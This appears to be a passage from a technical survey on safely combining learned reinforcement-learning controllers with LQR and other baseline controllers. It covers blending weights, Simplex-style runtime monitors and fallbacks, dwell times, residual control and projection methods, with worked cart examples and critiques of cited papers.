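Here λ is the weight's final value, CR is a constant for the baseline (27 for the cart), and σ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Q and R. The bound requires a smaller C_ℓ than stability alone may need, and it holds only if ε is below σ/(2‖R + BᵀPB‖). For the cart with an exact model, a linear policy meets this limit if its gain is between 0.43 and 0.81; the optimal gain is 0.618. The method therefore guarantees eventual stability for any ε, but it guarantees a bounded cost only when the policy is already nearly optimal. It lacks the finite robustness available for forecasts in a linear system.

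### The CartPole and charging experiments

Li and colleagues first test the method on CartPole, a simulated pole and cart, with four pre-trained reinforcement-learning agents. They design LQR for a pole and cart with twice the true masses. As the starting angle grows, two of the agents, A2C and PPO, become unstable, while the combined controller still stabilises the pole.

The tested controller replaces the theorem's fixed step α with a learned step of at most 0.2, so that it does not move to LQR too quickly. LQR and the agents also choose only the direction of a force of fixed size, so the baseline is no longer linear. The result is therefore evidence that the approach can work, but it does not test the proof.

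The second experiment simulates five chargers using charging records from a garage for electric vehicles. Its policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on data from May to August 2019. Arrivals had a clear peak until the pandemic spread them more evenly over the day.

| Test period | SAC, average total reward | Combined controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
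| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +27% |

The combined controller loses some reward on familiar data but gains more after the shift. However, the comparison leaves out LQR alone, so it does not show how much the blend adds. Since the weight can only fall, LQR may account for much of the gain. SAC's reward in 2021 was only 4 per cent below its level in late 2019, so the large difference reflects a higher reward for the combined controller more than a collapse of the learned policy. That rise is hard to explain because demand differed between the periods.

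The charging task also violates an assumption of the theorem. When a car arrives at an empty charger, the energy still to be delivered jumps from zero, even though the state and input were both zero. The paper acknowledges this and presents the result as evidence that the method works even when its assumptions don't hold.

### Steady wind and good policies

The condition that f is zero at the target fails when a car arrives, a steady wind blows or the reference moves. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the state converges to zero, but the usual LQR bound applies once the weight is zero.

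The decay also raises the cost under wind. Suppose the learned policy has found the clairvoyant response to a steady push w, which is −0.618x − w. Trusting it fully would give a cost ratio of 1. With α = 0.01, the weight falls to zero over 100 steps even if λ′ stays at 1, because the rule subtracts α at every step. The ratio then rises to LQR's 3.62, and it averages 3.44 over 1,000 steps. The rule cannot raise the weight again, even though the policy is optimal. The weight in Li's LAC can rise again, but LAC applies it only to forecasts.

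### Averaging responses to disturbances

Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), in *Combining Model-based Controller and ML Advice via Convex Reparameterization*, keep the average but change what each controller receives as its input. They define the natural state as the state the system would have reached with no control at all:

xⁿ(t) = Aᵗx(0) + w(t−1) + A w(t−2) + … + A^(t−1) w(0)

The controller can compute the natural state during operation by using the model to calculate each past disturbance. In disturbance-response control, both controllers then choose their actions based on recent natural states instead of the current state.

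The actual state is the natural state plus the accumulated effect of the inputs:

x(t) = xⁿ(t) + B u(t−1) + A B u(t−2) + … + A^(t−1) B u(0)

Past actions do not affect the natural state, so they do not affect either controller's later outputs. If the system applies a weighted average of the two input sequences, with fixed weights, its state is the same weighted average of the states each controller would have produced alone. The average of two bounded sequences is bounded, so blending preserves stability.

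The matrices F₁ and F₂ from above show the difference when the system starts at (1, 1) with no disturbance. If each controller reacts to the actual blended state, both state variables are at 6.25 after two steps and about 9,500 after ten. If each controller instead reacts to the state it would have reached running alone, both are at 2.25 after two steps and 0.04 after ten.

A policy trained on the current state must first be converted to this form. Shen and colleagues show that a function of the last h + 1 natural states can approximate the policy's actions with an error that shrinks exponentially in h. The result requires the policy to be Lipschitz and incrementally stable, where incremental stability means that two runs with the same disturbances converge even if they start from different states. An untrusted policy may not be incrementally stable. The algorithm assumes the policy has already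 been converted.

### The λ-CLEAC rule

The algorithm, λ-CLEAC, runs a simulation of each controller alongside the real system, using the reconstructed disturbances. Let x_ml be the state in the learned controller's simulation and R_mb a bound on the state under the baseline. The designer chooses a margin L, and the trust weight is

λ(t) = 1 if ‖x_ml(t)‖ ≤ R_mb + L, and otherwise L / (‖x_ml(t)‖ − R_mb)

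With R_mb = 2 and L = 3, the weight is 1 for a simulated state of 5 and 0.5 for a state of 8. In the second case, the weighted average of 8 and 2 is 5, which is the threshold. The weight rises again when the simulated state shrinks.

The method also assumes that all actions stay below some size U and that the uncontrolled system is stable, with ‖Aᵗ‖ ≤ C_A ρᵗ for some ρ below 1 (here a property of A, not of F). The standard cart violates the second assumption because it stays wherever a push leaves it. The problem is worse with A = 2, where a single push of 0.1 makes the natural state exceed 100,000 within twenty steps.

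A spring that pulls the cart back by a fifth of its distance at each step gives A = 0.8, so the method applies. If the wind blows steadily at 0.5 and the learned controller pushes with it at full strength, U = 1, the learned controller alone would take the cart to 7.5 metres, while LQR alone would hold it at 0.75. With L = 1, λ-CLEAC lets the cart reach 3.0 metres and then brings it back towards the threshold of 1.75. The cart overshoots because the weight changes over time, and the averaging argument is exact only for a fixed weight.

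The theorem covers that overshoot with an extra term:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ R_mb + L + 2C_A U‖B‖/(1 − ρ²)

For the spring cart, the theorem's bound is 7.3 metres. A stable system with bounded inputs and disturbances has a bounded state under any controller, and here that limit is 7.5 metres. If L is above 1.2, the theorem's bound is weaker than this limit. A direct estimate of the extra term also divides by 1 − ρ, which would raise the theorem's bound to 11.8 metres. The rule restrains the bad controller in the example, but the proven bound hardly reflects this.

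The result on performance is more useful. The regret of λ-CLEAC exceeds that of the learned controller by at most a constant times the sum of 1 − λ(t) over the task. If the learned controller's simulated state never crosses the threshold, λ stays at 1 and the blending adds no regret, unlike with the decaying weight. The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the size of the state. If a learned controller holds the spring cart at 1.7 metres, λ stays at 1 indefinitely, although the controller's cost is more than four times that of LQR.

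Shen and colleagues test the rule on a synthetic linear system with L = 10 and a learned controller that periodically becomes unstable. The weight falls when the learned controller becomes unstable and recovers when it stabilises, and the state stays below the theoretical bound. A larger L allows larger states and brings the cost closer to that of the learned controller. They also extend the method to systems whose matrices change over time and to systems with a small unknown model error that depends on the state. With this model error, the regret bound includes a term proportional to both the error and the length of the task.

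### Starting from the baseline's closed loop

Later methods remove the need for a stable uncontrolled system by closing the loop with the baseline first. The input becomes u = −Kx + v, where v is the learned contribution. The system that v acts on then has the matrix F in place of A, and F is stable by design. For the standard cart,

x(t+1) = 0.382 x(t) + v(t) + w(t)

If v depends only on past disturbances and never exceeds V, it acts like a clipped forecast, and the cart ends up within 1.618(W + V) of its target.

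This way of blending the actions is a case of the Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s. According to *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021), the parameterisation can represent every stabilising controller of a linear system through a stable system Q, and the closed-loop response is linear in Q.

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements. An observer predicts each measurement, and the learned component reacts to the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The learned component is a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of neural network that is stable for every choice of its parameters, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust them without making the controller unstable. Residual reinforcement learning, which adds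 a network's action to a baseline's as Yoo and colleagues do, usually does not enforce stability.

Model error brings back part of the feedback problem, because it makes the difference between measurement and prediction depend on the state. Suppose the model omits that the rail rolls the cart away by 0.1 of its distance each step, and the learned component multiplies the last unexpected movement by a gain of 6. With an exact model, this gain would only enlarge the effect of each push. With the model error, the cart's distance grows by about 5 per cent per step. To prevent this growth, the gain must stay below a limit, which is 5.18 here and falls as the model error rises.

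Barbara and colleagues want any two runs with the same known inputs to converge, because the controller then also behaves predictably in situations outside its training data. They show that unknown disturbances can destroy this property when the system is both nonlinear and only partly measured. The system then has only the weaker guarantee that its response to unknown disturbances is bounded. Limiting how strongly the network reacts can restore the full property under additional conditions.

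*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) also reconstructs disturbances from the model and obtains stability for every parameter value, but it assumes disturbance sequences with a finite norm, which rules out independent Gaussian noise. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a stable neural component to a quadrotor's tracking controller and reports training it entirely in simulation. For a baseline such as LQR on a nonlinear system, the most relevant extension is *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable nonlinear Youla dynamics* (2026). Earlier nonlinear versions need either a stable plant or a baseline that works from every starting state. But this one starts from a linear controller that stabilises the system only near the target, so its guarantee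 also holds only near the target.

From the start, these methods train the learned component as a response to disturbances. An existing policy that maps the current state to an action does not have this form, so the designer has to convert it, retrain it, or find a way to combine the unchanged policy with the baseline.

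## Switching to the fallback when a monitor demands it

An existing policy can be used unchanged if only one controller acts at a time. In the Simplex architecture, the learned policy normally has sole control, and a monitor switches to the fallback before the state leaves the region from which the fallback can recover. The usual reference is Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, a general term for safeguards that supervise a controller while it runs. Other forms alter the policy's action without switching controllers.

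### Why the state stays in the region

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on critical machines and to update control software during operation. The new software could contain errors without endangering the machine. A learned policy now takes the place of that software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes Simplex the runtime layer of its research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large neural networks.

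The guarantee relies on the state never leaving the recoverable region once the fallback takes over inside it, a property that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) includes in its definition of the region. The monitor lets a proposed action through only if every next state it could produce lies in the region. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the state stays in the region by definition. The guarantee holds for any policy, even one that outputs random numbers, but it requires a correct model, a correct bound on the disturbance and an accurate measurement of the state.

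Switching to the fallback also requires that a fault in the policy's software cannot stop the monitor. Nesti and colleagues run the policy in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, on the same chip. Their monitor also switches when the policy's output is late. Lateness is a realistic concern because their balancing pendulum needs a new input every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 outputs took 3.98 milliseconds.

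### The limit set by the actuator

Suppose the cart's rail is humped, so that the cart rolls away by 0.2 of its distance at each step. Its motor can move it by at most 0.5 and the wind by at most 0.1:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.1

From a distance x, the best response is to push back with 0.5. If the wind blows outwards at full strength, the next distance is 1.2x − 0.4, which is smaller than x only when x is below 2. At 2 the cart stays where it is, and beyond 2 it moves away, so no controller can guarantee a return from |x| = 2 or beyond. In general, this threshold is (U − W)/(a − 1) for a growth factor a, an input limit U and a disturbance bound W.

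The monitor must reject any action that could take the cart there, so it accepts u only if |1.2x + u| is below 1.9. At a distance of 1 it accepts every action the motor can deliver. At 1.5 it accepts only actions below 0.1, and at 1.9 only those below −0.38, which push back almost as hard as the motor can.

If the gusts reach 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit falls to 1.5. A cart that the monitor accepted at 1.8 is then lost if the wind keeps blowing outwards, because even full input lets it drift to 1.86, 1.93 and 2.02. The monitor can calculate each push afterwards and detect that the wind exceeds the assumed bound, but by then the cart is already too far out. Assuming 0.2 from the start would have protected the cart, but it would also have shrunk the region by a quarter. Model errors can also lower the limit, for example to 1.6 if the true growth factor is 1.25, about 4 per cent more than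 assumed.

### Regions from a Lyapunov function

With several state variables, an engineer can rarely find the limit by hand, but the Riccati solution P offers a simple alternative. Under LQR without disturbances, xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function, which means it falls at every step. A state that starts in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c therefore stays there.

For a single input, the largest input that LQR commands anywhere in the ellipsoid is √(c·KP⁻¹Kᵀ), so c must be small enough to keep this within the actuator limit U. Limits on the state give similar upper bounds on c. The ellipsoid must also be large enough that the disturbance cannot push the state out of it, which sets a lower bound on c.

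For the humped rail with cost x² + u², the LQR gain is 0.794, the ceiling corresponds to a distance of 0.63, and the floor corresponds to 0.17. The Lyapunov region covers less than a third of the distance from which the cart can return. It excludes every state where LQR would exceed the motor's limit, even though LQR with a clipped input can return the cart from any distance below 2.

Nesti and colleagues use such an ellipsoid for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright. Their fallback is a linear feedback law, which they design by choosing the closed-loop eigenvalues directly instead of using LQR. They search for the largest ellipsoid from which the fallback can recover and scale P so that the boundary is at xᵀPx = 1. They then simulate the fallback from a grid of points on the boundary while varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5 per cent. It recovered every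 time, though they point out that sampling cannot prove that it always will.

### Regions from reachability

Reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can get to, can extend a small certified region. Even against the worst wind, the cart can get from 0.86 to the region below 0.63 in one step, because 1.2 × 0.86 − 0.4 is about 0.63. It can get there from 1.05 in two steps, from 1.45 in five and from 1.78 in ten. As the number of steps grows, the starting distance approaches 2, the limit found above.

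For some machines, a formula can define the recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so its recoverable region is the set of states where the nearest obstacle is farther away than this distance.

Nonlinear systems need more computation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study a wheeled robot that must stay within one metre of a path. They find a small ellipsoid in which neighbouring trajectories converge. They then divide the other states into cells and keep a cell if every trajectory from it enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds without breaking the one-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

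The robot can recover from different states on a left bend than on a right one. Jäger and colleagues therefore compute a separate region for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor uses only the states that lie in the regions for all upcoming curvatures. A single region valid for every possible curvature would be much smaller, so the monitor would interrupt the policy more often.

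### How far ahead the monitor looks

A monitor that checks only the present state can act too late. The cart is still recoverable at 1.9, but if the policy then pushes it outwards with 0.5, the cart reaches at least 2.68. The monitor must either predict the action's effect or switch earlier.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to switch earlier, which is to shrink the region by the farthest the state can move in one step. The cart can move up to 1.0 in one step while it is within 2 of its mark, so this monitor would switch at a distance of 1. It would then overrule a policy that was correctly steering the cart back from 1.5.

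Nesti and colleagues state that the guarantee needs a one-step prediction, but their pendulum monitor doesn't make one, so the proof does not cover it. They left the prediction out to save computing time and because their ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true region. The omission never caused a failure in their tests. In the run they show on real hardware, a push sends the learned controller towards instability, and the fallback keeps the pole from falling and later returns control.

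Jäger and colleagues measured how much prediction a real robot needs. They reversed the policy's steering at random moments on circular paths and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted:

| Prediction | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.7 m |

Predicting one step ahead had been enough in 4,000 simulated runs, where the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. Those simulations used the same equations as the region. A real robot's wheels slip and its motors respond with a delay, so it keeps moving off course after the fallback takes over. The longer prediction compensates by making the monitor switch sooner. But Jäger and colleagues chose its length by testing, and they would have to include slip and delay in the model to restore the proof.

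Another test paired the monitor with a neural network that imitates recorded human driving. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of an urban path in three runs. The fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This test was less demanding than the steering faults, because the network rarely made a serious mistake.

### Why frequent switching is dangerous

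Switching too often between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. With the matrices F₁ and F₂ from the blending example, alternating at every step makes the state grow by a factor of about 16.5 every two steps. Each controller turns the deviation in one variable into a larger deviation in the other, and the system switches to the other controller before that deviation dies out.

The state decays again when each controller is held for six steps, shrinking to 0.56 of its size over each twelve-step cycle. With only five steps, it still grows by a factor of 1.56 every ten steps.

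The minimum time that a controller must stay in charge is called the dwell time. If both controllers satisfy ‖F^t‖ ≤ Cρ^t, a spell of τ steps is certain to shrink the state when Cρ^τ is below 1, which means

τ > ln C / ln(1/ρ)

For the pair, ρ = 0.65 and C = 11.2 give τ > 5.6, so the formula also requires six steps.

Hespanha and Morse showed in 1999 that the spells need to be long enough only on average. After N switches in T steps, the state is at most C^(N+1) ρ^T times its starting size, so the bound tends to zero if the average spell exceeds the τ in the formula, even if some switches come close together. A burst of switches can still raise the bound sharply, because each additional switch can multiply it by C, here 11.2.

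These results require both controllers to be stable, but an untrusted policy may not be. A monitor also cannot keep a bad policy in charge for six steps to satisfy a dwell time. Simplex therefore applies the minimum dwell time only to the fallback and relies on the region for protection. The monitor never accepts an action that could take the state outside that region, whatever the switching pattern.

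Staying in the region does not ensure good control, though. Suppose the policy on the humped rail always pushes outwards with 0.5, and the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as it can accept an action. Without wind, the cart stays recoverable but soon moves back and forth between about 0.9 and 1.9 metres from its mark.

A sudden change of controller can also make the input jump. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists these abrupt transitions and the design of the switching rule as the two main difficulties of Simplex, and uses a gradually changing weight instead. But the intermediate blends in a gradual handover may be unstable. With the same pair of controllers, reducing the policy's weight from 0.9 to 0.1 in nine equal steps makes the state (1, 1) grow to about 1,750 times its initial size. With an immediate switch to the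 baseline, the state grows to only 3.2 times its initial size before it decays.

### Returning control to the policy

The simplest return rule uses a second, smaller region. Nesti and colleagues switch to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 and return control to the learned policy when it falls below 0.1. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the distance from the origin, the return boundary is about 32 per cent of the way from the origin to the switching boundary. This gap prevents the system from switching back and forth at a single boundary.

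The inner boundary must be larger than the distance at which the fallback settles. Under a steady push of 0.1, LQR on the humped rail settles at a distance of 0.17, so a monitor that waits for a distance below 0.15 would never return control to the policy, however good the policy is.

Another option is to return control to the learned policy after a certain time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the average dwell time to decide when the fallback has stabilised the system enough to switch back. A timer needs no second region, but it must be long enough for the slowest recovery, so the wait is often longer than necessary. Jäger and colleagues therefore avoid fixed waiting times and return control once the robot enters the small ellipsoid.

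The paper argues that no dwell time is needed there because the ellipsoid comes from a Lyapunov function that all the controllers share. This would be true if the learned policy also reduced that function, but the paper does not show that it does. The robot stays safe because the monitor continues to check every action after the return.

All of these rules depend only on the state, which can improve while the cause of the failure remains. If a sensor is broken or the wind is still outside the policy's training conditions, the policy will probably fail again soon after it regains control. A monitor can count interventions and keep the fallback in control after several in a short time. Nesti and colleagues use a stricter rule on a corridor rover, requiring a person to confirm every emergency stop before the policy may drive again.

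### More than one fallback

A single fallback has to compromise between recovering from many states and recovering quickly. Jäger and colleagues use two versions of the same path-following controller, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one. The policy may act as long as either version could recover. After a handover, the monitor changes to another fallback only if that one has a shorter worst-case recovery time, which limits the number of changes.

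In simulation, the policy kept control until it was on average 0.44 metres from the path when both fallbacks were available, compared with 0.41 with only the slower one and 0.39 with only the faster one. On the real robot, having both fallbacks was less safe when the prediction covered ten steps. The robot stayed within one metre of the path with either fallback alone, but exceeded that limit three times with both. On the tightest circle, the violation occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. A 15-step prediction prevented violations with both available as well.

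Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallbacks that differ in how often they compute an input. A slower one leaves processor time for other tasks. The designer sets a deadline for the return to normal operation, which they convert into a required decay of xᵀPx per sample:

α = 1 − (r_P / r_S)^(2/k)

Here r_S is the distance to the farthest safe state, r_P is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary of the normal operating region, and k is the number of samples before the deadline. For the state to return from a distance of 1.0 to 0.25 within ten samples, xᵀPx must fall by 24 per cent per sample.

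The derivation leaves out the constant C, which allows for temporary growth. At the deadline, the state can therefore be up to C times farther out than intended. The design conditions also include no disturbance, so wind would require an additional margin.

Their simulations of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum show how the deadline limits the choice of fallback. The aircraft could use sampling periods of up to 300 milliseconds when it had 2.5 seconds to recover, but only up to 120 milliseconds when it had one second. The pendulum fallbacks designed for a one-second recovery had regions too small to be useful. With the longer deadlines, all the trajectories they plot recovered in time.

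Adhikary and Dey keep each fallback active for at least two samples to prevent endless switching. Two samples are not always enough. If the controllers in the unstable pair alternated every two steps, the state would still grow 16-fold every four steps. The designer has to derive the minimum from the controllers in use.

### An LQR backup that also controls timing

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy choose an input and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication but leave the system without feedback for longer. Before each interval, the monitor uses a linear model to predict a critical angle at the interval's end. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold, LQR takes over and computes a new input after the shortest interval.

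The threshold has to leave LQR enough force to recover. Haroon and colleagues set it below U/|K_θ|, the angle at which the angle term alone would reach the input limit U. On the pendulum, the threshold is 1.9 degrees below that angle. A high angular velocity can still push the total LQR input past the limit, so their proof separately assumes that the total stays within it.

Under that assumption, xᵀPx provably does not rise while LQR acts on the linear model, although the angle may still grow for a while. The result also depends on the update rate. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the shortest interval was 0.04 seconds, but LQR is stable only with intervals below about 0.037 seconds. The largest eigenvalue of the closed loop has a magnitude of 1.19, so the fallback would have been unstable. The policy never triggered it in the tests, so the successful flights are not evidence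 that the fallback works.

On the three simpler systems, where LQR satisfies the condition, the monitor intervened more often as the pushes grew, and every run finished safely. With a CartPole 30 per cent lighter than in training, LQR took over in 13.9 per cent of steps and the average interval fell by 37 per cent. Training with randomly varied masses removed this sensitivity.

### Training with the fallback active

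A policy makes its most dangerous mistakes early in training, when its actions are almost random. An active fallback makes training on a real machine possible, but it also changes what the policy learns.

Thorat, Singh and Nayek (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, use LQR to reduce the shaking of a simulated structure while a policy learns to damp it. They add half the LQR input to the policy's action, without a monitor. They design the LQR controller with an arbitrary model that has a mass of 1.6 and a stiffness of 181, while the true values are 1 and 100. The controller still reduces vibration, and the structure shakes much less during training than with the policy alone.

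The result is less surprising given that the true structure is stable without control. The assumed model has a damping of −0.5, so an LQR design that stabilises it must add more than 0.5. The true structure already has a damping of 0.4, so the LQR input can only make its motion decay faster. If the machine were unstable, or the model had the direction of the force wrong, an arbitrary LQR design could make training more dangerous.

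After training, the policy and LQR together shook less than LQR alone and used less force. But the LQR term was still active in this test, and the policy also receives the LQR input as part of its observations. Thorat and colleagues do not report a test without the LQR term, so their results don't show how much the policy depends on LQR.

A policy trained with an added LQR term is likely to depend on it somewhat, because the policy learns to control the machine and LQR together. On the humped rail, half the LQR gain lowers the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.80. A policy that outputs −0.1x then seems to work well, since it lowers the factor further to 0.70. Without LQR, the same policy leaves the factor at 1.1, and the cart runs away.

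A switching fallback can also mislead the policy through its training data. Suppose the policy proposes +0.5 when the cart is at 1.9, and the fallback applies −0.5 instead. Without wind, the cart moves to 1.78. If the training data pair this result with the proposed action, the policy learns that pushing outwards brings the cart closer to its mark. The designer can avoid this by recording the action actually applied, or by penalising each intervention.

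Haroon and colleagues use a penalty of 100 for each intervention and tell the policy whether the monitor overruled it at the previous step. The trained policies rarely needed the fallback under normal conditions. On CartPole, LQR took over in 0.04 per cent of steps. But the method depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, a common one, either chose the shortest interval or repeatedly triggered the monitor.

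Training policies without the fallback and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on CartPole. On the 12-variable drone, the interval hardly changed, but the deviations in tilt roughly doubled. The drone policy trained with the fallback never triggered it after training, so this difference must come from the fallback's effect during training.

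This comparison shows that the fallback and its penalty help training, but it does not separate their effects. It also does not test whether a policy trained with a fallback works without one. That test would require switching off the fallback after training and running the same policy under the same disturbances. The high intervention rate on the lighter CartPole suggests that the result would depend on how far conditions had changed. A policy whose fallback always intervened early has also had little training in states beyond the threshold, so it may fail there if the designer later raises the threshold to give it more freedom.

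## Limiting how far the learned action may depart from the baseline

A monitor that switches controllers discards the learned action entirely, even when a small change would have made it safe. The alternative is to let the policy act at every step but confine its action to a set that contains the baseline's action.

### Residual control with bounded authority

In residual control, the policy adds a correction r(t) to the LQR input, and the designer limits its size to δ:

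u(t) = −K x(t) + r(t), with ‖r(t)‖ ≤ δ

Like a clipped forecast, the correction acts as one more push on the cart, so it raises the LQR bound from 1.618W to at most 1.618(W + δ). This holds for any policy, including one that reacts to the state, because the correction stays within δ however large the state becomes. If the cart may stray by one metre and W is 0.1, the designer can allow a δ of up to 0.518. The limit is much tighter in a loop with transient growth. In the two-variable loop from the LQR analysis, a steady correction of δ on the second variable moves the first by 40δ.

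The same δ limits how much the policy can help. Under a steady push of 0.5, LQR alone leaves the cart 0.81 metres from its target. With δ = 0.2, the best correction cancels 0.2 of the push and reduces the offset to 0.49 metres, while the worst adds 0.2 and increases it to 1.13 metres. The cost ratio is 3.62 for LQR alone, 1.94 with the best correction and 6.13 with the worst. A policy can cancel a push completely only if δ is at least as large as the push.

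The bound also doesn't ensure that the cart returns to its mark. If the policy outputs 0.8x near the mark, the distance grows by a factor of 1.182 per step until the correction reaches its limit, and the cart comes to rest 1.618δ from the mark even without wind. Limiting the correction to a fraction κ of the distance restores convergence for any κ below 0.618. But the correction must then be zero at the mark, so the policy cannot remove a steady offset. With κ = 0.5, it can at best reduce the offset from 1.618w to 0.894w.

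When the actuator has a limit, it matters whether the controller clips the LQR input before or after adding the learned correction. On the humped rail from the switching analysis, clipped LQR can return the cart from any distance below 2. If the controller clips the LQR input first and then adds a harmful correction of 0.2, only 0.3 of the motor's 0.5 remains to return the cart, and the threshold falls to 1. Adding the correction first and clipping the sum keeps the threshold at 2, because far from the mark the LQR input is large enough to outweigh the correction.

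Adetifa, Donatus and Udekwe (2026), in *Residual reinforcement learning for disturbance-resilient control under modeling uncertainties*, apply residual control to the pitch rate of a simulated aircraft that is unstable without control. Their baseline is a PID controller, which combines the error with its running sum and its rate of change. They report less overshoot and tracking error than with PID or the learned controller alone, including under large pitching disturbances. The limits they specify are on the elevator's deflection (25 degrees either way) and speed (60 degrees per second). These limits apply to the total input, so they still allow a learned correction as large as the elevator's whole range, which can cancel the baseline. The bound above therefore requires a separate, smaller limit on the correction.

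### Projection onto a ball around the baseline's action

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies a general form of this limit called PROP, for projection pursuit policy. At each step, PROP applies the action closest to the learned action within a ball of radius R(t) around the baseline's action. A learned action already inside the ball is unchanged. With a constant radius, this is residual control with δ = R.

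If the policy supplies only an action, PROP sets the radius to λ times the distance between the baseline's action and the learned one. The closest point then lies a fraction λ of the way from the baseline's action to the learned one, so PROP becomes the fixed blend described earlier, with the same risk of instability. The radius doesn't prevent instability by itself because it grows with the distance between the two actions.

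Two assumptions replace a stability proof. The first is that the effects of perturbations die out under the baseline. If two copies of a system start with slightly different states and actions and then both follow the baseline, their distance after k steps must be at most s(k) times the initial distance, where the sum of all the s(k) is finite. Li and colleagues measure the distance between probability distributions with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the cart under LQR, a difference of 1 in a single input causes later position differences of 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on, which add up to 1.618.

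The second assumption is that the action set is bounded, with diameter γ. The blend can then depart from the baseline by at most λγ, and the effects of all past departures add up to a finite amount. For example, if the unstable even blend of F₁ and F₂ cannot depart from the baseline by more than δ, the state settles about 16δ from the target instead of growing without limit, although the loop is still unstable near the target.

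For an unstable system with a limited actuator, the first assumption cannot hold everywhere. On the humped rail, the gap between two carts at 2.1 and 2.2 metres grows by 20 per cent per step even at full input. The designer would have to restrict the analysis to the recoverable region and show separately that PROP keeps the system there.

### What a fixed blend can achieve

Li and colleagues measure performance by the expected cost divided by the optimal expected cost. Let ROB be the baseline's worst-case value of this ratio. They prove that the fixed blend has

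consistency 1 + O((1 − λ)γ) and robustness ROB + O(λγ)

A larger λ improves the first and worsens the second. For any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, the bound on the excess cost grows in proportion to the task's length, even if the learned policy is perfect, because the blend keeps departing from that policy.

The paper also proves that the fixed blend cannot improve on both terms at once. It cannot have both consistency 1 + o((1 − λ)γ) and robustness ROB + o(λγ), where o(x) denotes a quantity that becomes negligible relative to x. The paper's introduction and proof swap the two o terms, but the version in the theorem is the one that matches the upper bounds.

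This impossibility result applies only to the procedure with a fixed λ, not to every controller without access to a value function. The λ-CLEAC rule, for example, adjusts its weight using only the model and the two controllers' actions. Li and colleagues list more general procedures of this kind as future work.

### Setting the radius from a learned value function

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a value function Q̃(x, u) as well as a policy. It estimates the total cost from now on if the controller applies u in state x and acts well afterwards, and the learned action is the u that minimises it. After each step, the controller can compare the old estimate with what happened:

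d(t) = cost of the last step + min over v of Q̃(x(t), v) − Q̃(x(t−1), u(t−1))

This is the temporal-difference (TD) error. A positive value means that the last step turned out worse than predicted.

Suppose the cart's value function assumes no wind. At one metre, the learned action is −0.618 and the predicted total cost is 1.618. Without wind, the TD error is zero. If a gust adds 0.5 to the cart's position, leaving it at 0.882 instead of 0.382, the cost of the step is 1.382 and the predicted cost from the new position is 1.259. Their sum exceeds the original prediction by 1.02, which is the TD error.

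PROP adds up these errors and shrinks the radius accordingly:

R(t) = max{0, η(t) − (β/L_Q) Σ d(s)}

Here η(t) is the distance between the learned action and the baseline's, L_Q bounds how steeply Q̃ changes with the action, and β sets the weight of the errors. The controller applies the learned action unchanged while the total is zero or negative, and applies only the baseline action when the total is positive and large enough.

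Li and colleagues prove that for some β this version has consistency 1 and robustness ROB + o(1), where the o(1) term vanishes as the task gets longer. Over a long task, the controller would thus do about as well as the better of the policy and the baseline. In the robustness proof, they set β large enough that the radius falls to zero once the total becomes positive. The proof therefore in effect covers switching to the baseline, and reveals little about the gradual adjustment that a moderate β produces.

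The proof also requires the value function's error to stay below a constant that does not depend on the task's length. The paper derives this from the smoothness of the cost function, but smooth costs do not imply it. A value function can lead to the best action in every state and still underestimate each future step's cost by the same amount c. Every TD error is then c too high, and the total eventually grows large enough to trigger the switch to the baseline even though the policy is optimal. An overestimate is more dangerous because it makes the total negative, and later failures must offset that before they can trigger the switch.

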